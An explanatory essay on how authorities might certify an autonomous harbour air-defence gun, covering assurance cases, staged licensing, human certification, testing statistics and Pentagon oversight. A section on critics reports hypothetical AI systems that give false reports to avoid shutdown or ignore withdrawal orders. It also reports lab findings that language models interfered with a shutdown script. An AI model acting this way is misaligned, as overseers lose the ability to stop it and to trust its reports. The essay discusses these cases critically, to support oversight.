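The authority must decide whether the test results, proofs and plans for the harbour system justify letting the gun fire by itself. Each piece of evidence covers a different part of the system and depends on different assumptions. An assurance case connects them. It starts with the claim the developers want the authority to accept, divides it into smaller claims, and lists the evidence and assumptions behind each one.

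### An assurance case for the harbour

The top claim might be that the tested version of the system, inside its mission domain, will miss fewer than 1 in 20 intruders and attack fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the crewed aircraft it encounters. Five smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Main evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain: the gun fires only in the approved area and conditions | Tests at each limit and just beyond it | The visibility meter sticks, or operators renew the authorisation out of habit |
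| Recognition: errors stay below the limits | 2,995 independent encounters with crewed aircraft, without an error; separate flights by replica intruders | Real traffic differs from the test aircraft |
| Robustness: errors stay within the agreed limits in haze, with unfamiliar objects and under deception | Flights in haze, 29 unfamiliar types of object, ten days of attempts by an opposing team | An enemy finds a trick that the team missed |
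| Decisions: the gun never fires when its rules forbid it | A model check of all 1,152 states, and tests of the stop command | The software's record of the situation is wrong |
| Updates: the evidence applies to the version in use | Version records, and independent tests of each update | Someone loads an untested version |

The last column lists the assumptions the authority should check after approval. If a flying club opens across the bay, the air traffic changes and the recognition claim may no longer hold, even though the gun is the same. Each assumption therefore needs a named person who checks it and can suspend the approval.

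The top claim can remain doubtful even when each smaller claim is well supported. If each of the five smaller claims had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong could be as high as 25 per cent. Keeping that total at 5 per cent would mean allowing each claim only 1 per cent, which would raise the number of error-free encounters needed for the recognition claim from 2,995 to 4,603. But nobody can reliably turn the opposing team's failure to fool the system into a percentage, so a single confidence figure for the whole case would be partly a guess.

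An assurance case can also become a formality. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when a fire destroyed one over Afghanistan in 2006 and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open. The harbour authority could reduce this risk by paying a second team to look for flaws in the argument.

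### The authority's choices

Suppose the file shows 2,995 encounters with crewed aircraft by day but only 150 at dusk, all without an error. The opposing team got 1 of 10 intruders past the system by day and 4 of 10 at dusk, against a limit of 1 in 5. The rest of the case holds.

The authority can't approve the whole domain, because the system failed the deception test at dusk. There were also too few dusk flights, since 150 encounters without an error rule out only error rates above about 1 in 50.

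It could narrow the domain by ending permission at sunset. The original domain ran until 20 minutes after sunset, so the port would lose 20 minutes of protection a day. It could instead demand more tests, but dusk is short, and at four flights an evening the missing 2,845 encounters would take almost two years. The developers would also still have to fix the weakness that the opposing team found. An extra 20 minutes of protection a day doesn't justify two years of flights unless attackers have started to come at that time.

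Another option is to require an operator to confirm every shot at dusk. If the system might wrongly propose 1 in 50 crewed aircraft as targets, the operator has to catch at least 95 per cent of these mistakes to bring the rate down to 1 in 1,000. Testers could check this by showing operators 59 wrong proposals and seeing whether they reject every one. The system has made no such mistakes at dusk so far, so the testers would have to stage them. Confirmation also wouldn't help with the intruders that got past, because the operator sees only what the system reports.

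Refusal makes sense when approving the system for a smaller operating domain would not solve the problem. For example, if the developers had trained the network on the test flights, none of the recognition results would count as evidence, whether from noon or dusk. Refusing leaves the port exposed, so an official with enough authority might accept a higher risk. The record should then state that higher risk, because the port's need for a gun is not evidence of how well the gun works.

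On these results I would expect most authorities to approve daytime use and stop at sunset.

 

### Licensing a machine in stages

Approval can also widen in steps, as it does for a trainee pilot who flies with an instructor before flying alone. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, developed this idea for the Air Force Research Laboratory. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) bases the testing of autonomous systems on licences that can widen in this way.

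The harbour system's first licence might let it track aircraft and report them. A second might let it aim and propose targets while an operator approves each shot, and a third might let it fire by itself, by day, in a closed port. Each licence would carry restrictions. Engineers who verify software often write down preconditions, which state what must be true before a function runs. Tate and colleagues observe that these translate naturally into limits on the environment or mission. For example, the harbour software needs a radar range to calculate wingspan, so the licence would forbid firing when the radar is down.

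The steps provide useful evidence only if someone records the mistakes that the operator prevents. Suppose the operator rejects 3 of 600 proposals because the target is a protected aircraft. The record would show no false engagements, even though the gun would have engaged three protected aircraft without the operator.

Licensing a machine has one advantage over licensing a person. Examiners can only watch what a driver does, but with software they can also use mathematical methods to examine how it reaches its decisions. Tate and colleagues add that several authorities can check the same proof independently. A second country could rerun the harbour's model check in seconds but would need months to repeat the flights.

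The comparison with people also fails in other ways. A driving test can be short because the examiner already knows a lot about people, including that anyone who recognises a bus will recognise one lying on its side. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings gives examples of an image classifier that was unreliable on vehicles in unusual positions. A driving licence also covers one person, while a software licence may cover 40 identical guns that all make the same mistake. Drivers have reasons to avoid losing their licences, but penalties cannot deter a gun, so they have to fall on the people who build or use it.

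Unlike people, who usually get better with experience, a learning system may get worse. Tate and colleagues expect the performance and limitations of a system that keeps learning to change after it is first certified, and conclude that most such systems will need continuous certification. This brings back the burden of testing every update.

### Certification in place of human control

Many campaigners want every autonomous weapon to remain under "meaningful human control". Cummings thinks the phrase is too vague to be useful, because control could mean launching a weapon from 4,000 miles away or watching it until impact with the power to abort. She also argues that people do such jobs badly under time pressure, and would replace the phrase with "meaningful human certification".

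She gives two examples. In 1994, two US F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter, but the controller talking to the F-15 pilots did not know this. One investigation counted 130 contributing human errors. In 1999, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the planners had faulty maps and did not catch the mistake in review.

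Cummings concludes that people exercise the most meaningful control when they decide in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions. She proposes a two-level certification in which senior decision-makers certify that a target is legitimate, and engineers certify that the weapon can identify and engage it better than people could in similar circumstances. By her account, the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard against buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets. Weapons that use machine learning to find moving targets did not meet it in 2019, and she did not expect them to soon. If they ever do, she thinks militaries would be obliged to use them.

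Her argument about time pressure applies well to the harbour. She notes that even an attentive person takes about half a second to react, which is almost a third of the 1.6 seconds the operator has for each aircraft when ten arrive together. A decision made the day before about which aircraft to exclude is likely to be better than one made in that time.

But the embassy bombing does not support her proposal well. The bomb went where its users sent it, so certifying the weapon would not have prevented the mistake, and the human review that should have certified the target failed. Cummings accepts that such mistakes happen but says it is at least clear who is accountable. A person watching the target might still have stopped the bomb. This suggests that control during the attack and certification before it catch different mistakes, and an authority can require both.

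"Better than human" is also hard to measure. Suppose operators wrongly attack 1 in 100 protected aircraft and the machine attacks 1 in 200. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, testers would need about 4,700 encounters each for the operators and the machine. They would also have to choose which humans to compare it with, since a tired operator with 16 seconds to decide is much easier to outperform than a team with a day. A machine with a lower average error rate could still wrongly attack one group, such as rescue helicopters, more often than humans do, and repeat that error in every harbour.

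Cummings would also end US weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. This would give them a strong reason to look for faults before a sale, but it might also make them reluctant to share what they find. A manufacturer could also fairly object to paying for an accident outside the certified domain. Clear limits on the mission would help a court decide who was at fault.

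Another objection is that a certificate can make people trust a weapon too much. Patriot's operators had learned to trust its software before the system fired on friendly aircraft, and official approval might encourage the same habit. The certificate should therefore list known weaknesses where the operator will see them, for example that the harbour system has had hardly any test flights at dusk.

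### The argument that testing cannot work

Some critics think the evidence can never be good enough. Colijn and Podar (2025) argue in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that autonomous weapons may behave unpredictably even after rigorous testing, and that diplomats in the UN expert group place too much confidence in testing and oversight. The paper lists nine risks, and the support for them varies widely.

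A model loses accuracy when the world changes, and there is a research survey on detecting this. For example, armies may change their uniforms, which would confuse a recogniser, and legal definitions may change too. People also have little understanding of how a neural network reaches a particular output.

People can sometimes measure what they don't understand, contrary to what Colijn and Podar claim. A test on representative traffic counts errors from every cause, including causes nobody thought of. If the harbour system makes no errors in 2,995 encounters with such traffic, the testers can bound its total error rate without knowing how the network works. The bound stops applying when the traffic changes or an enemy searches for a weakness, so Colijn and Podar's criticism is much stronger for a weapon that roams a battlefield than for a gun in a closed port.

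Other parts of the paper are speculative, and it has no test data on any weapon. Colijn and Podar imagine a weapon meant to reduce gunfire that starts attacking construction sites and fireworks because they are loud. In another scenario, a surveillance system performs well in tests but reports false targets in use, to avoid being shut down for poor performance. In a third, a weapon ignores an order to withdraw because withdrawing conflicts with its goal of defending a position.

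The scenarios also assume certain kinds of system. A weapon can exploit a badly chosen reward only if it learns from rewards or plans to increase them. In the harbour system, a frozen recogniser turns images into labels and explicit rules choose the action, so it is hard to see how the system would plan to avoid a shutdown. Colijn and Podar use "grokking" for unforeseen adaptation, but the term normally means a sudden, late improvement during training, which a frozen model cannot undergo.

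Weapons that use general-purpose AI agents deserve more concern. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some language models interfered with a shutdown script in laboratory tests. Certifiers of a weapon built on such a model should test whether the weapon obeys a stop command mid-task, and should require that its stop switch be in separate hardware that the model cannot reach.

### Who is able to judge

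The people who review an assurance case must understand it and be free to reject it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the Pentagon's arrangements for this in an audit of the department's responsible-AI work, published in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a central AI office that writes guidance and military services and agencies that carry it out.

The office's Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, but also to speed up adoption and reduce policy barriers, and these tasks can conflict. In August 2025, the department put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of the whole AI office, which had previously reported to the deputy secretary. The same under secretary helps decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter development. A specialist who wants to delay a weapon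 may now have to persuade a superior whose job is to develop new technology, though none of this shows that anyone has suppressed a bad result.

In GAO's survey of officials from ten AI projects, six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment, according to KJZZ. This may be more reassuring than if they had identified none, because most military projects carry risks and these teams had at least looked for them. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets. Seven expected monitoring after deployment and three were unsure, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

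Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with anything from 7 to 65 per cent of all projects, and this sample was not random. The survey took place in summer 2025, so some answers may also be out of date.

Seven of the division's ten posts were vacant in February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill them during the reorganisation. According to Military Times, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were unfinished in April, and the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that gap. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing needs, but had done neither by 22 October.

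Certifiers also need access to the supplier's models and training data. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an Air Force response to the survey complained that contractors' proprietary models were not transparent about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A certifier who cannot see the harbour's training data cannot check whether the dusk images all came from one flight. The buyer should require this access in the contract, because the supplier has little reason to grant it later.

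The Pentagon has a separate office that judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that the services would not be the only judges of the weapons they wanted to buy. In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and to end its contractor support. He cited redundant and non-essential work and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

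There appears to be no public count of the tests that the smaller office has dropped or shortened, so the effect on autonomous weapons is uncertain. The danger is that the office will rely more on reports from the services and manufacturers. Suppose that checking a file like the harbour's takes two specialists three months. An office with six specialists could check 12 files a year, and a single weapon with monthly updates might use most of that capacity.

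Better testing need not slow everything down. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that in December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's test policies, partly so that troops could get weapons sooner. A harbour developer who learns in the first month about the weakness at dusk can fix it far more cheaply than one who learns just before delivery.

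### Combat as a test

Under Project Agincourt, the Pentagon would choose which autonomous systems to expand based on how they perform in competitions, exercises and combat. According to MeriTalk, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, promised in an October letter that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that commanders in each region could choose their own mix. The letter gave no start date for operational testing.

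The project is meant to create a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memorandum that sets dates for guidance to the services, talks with Congress and the nomination of a commander. It reports no deadlines for test standards or error limits.

West and Strasiser have a point about the limits of paper evidence. The Nimrod lost over Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case, and no test range fully reproduces an enemy who adapts, jams the link and attacks when the crew is tired. Combat records can also be used to estimate how often a system fails to stop an attacker. If the harbour gun stopped 57 of 60 real attackers, its estimated miss rate would be 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 14 per cent.

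False engagements can go unrecorded, which makes a clean record much weaker evidence. If investigators discover only one in four, the record would have to stay clean for about 12,000 encounters, instead of 2,995, to show that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. In a closed port where the gun encounters about 11 stray aircraft a week, that would take more than 20 years. The one-in-four figure would be a guess unless somebody had investigated a sample thoroughly.

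Combat records can also make the worse of two weapons look better. Suppose gun A faces 80 easy attacks and stops 72, then faces 20 hard ones and stops 8. Gun B faces 20 easy attacks and stops 19, then faces 80 hard ones and stops 40. B is better against both kinds, stopping 95 per cent of easy attacks to A's 90 per cent, and 50 per cent of hard ones to A's 40 per cent. But A stops 80 per cent of attacks overall and B only 59 per cent, because commanders sent B to the more dangerous harbour. A department that looked only at the totals would drop the better gun.

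Competitions avoid this problem if every system faces the same attacks, but scoring only the aircraft stopped would reward the harbour system's lower confidence threshold, which catches more intruders and might also raise four times as many false alarms. The organisers could fly protected aircraft through the same airspace and disqualify any system that raised more than a fixed number of false alarms.

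For combat, the department would need to keep the sensor recordings from every engagement and compare them with air traffic records. Investigators from outside the unit could also choose 50 engagements at random, recover the wreckage where possible and identify what the gun hit. If they found a protected aircraft that the unit had recorded as an intruder, that would show that the ordinary record was missing mistakes.
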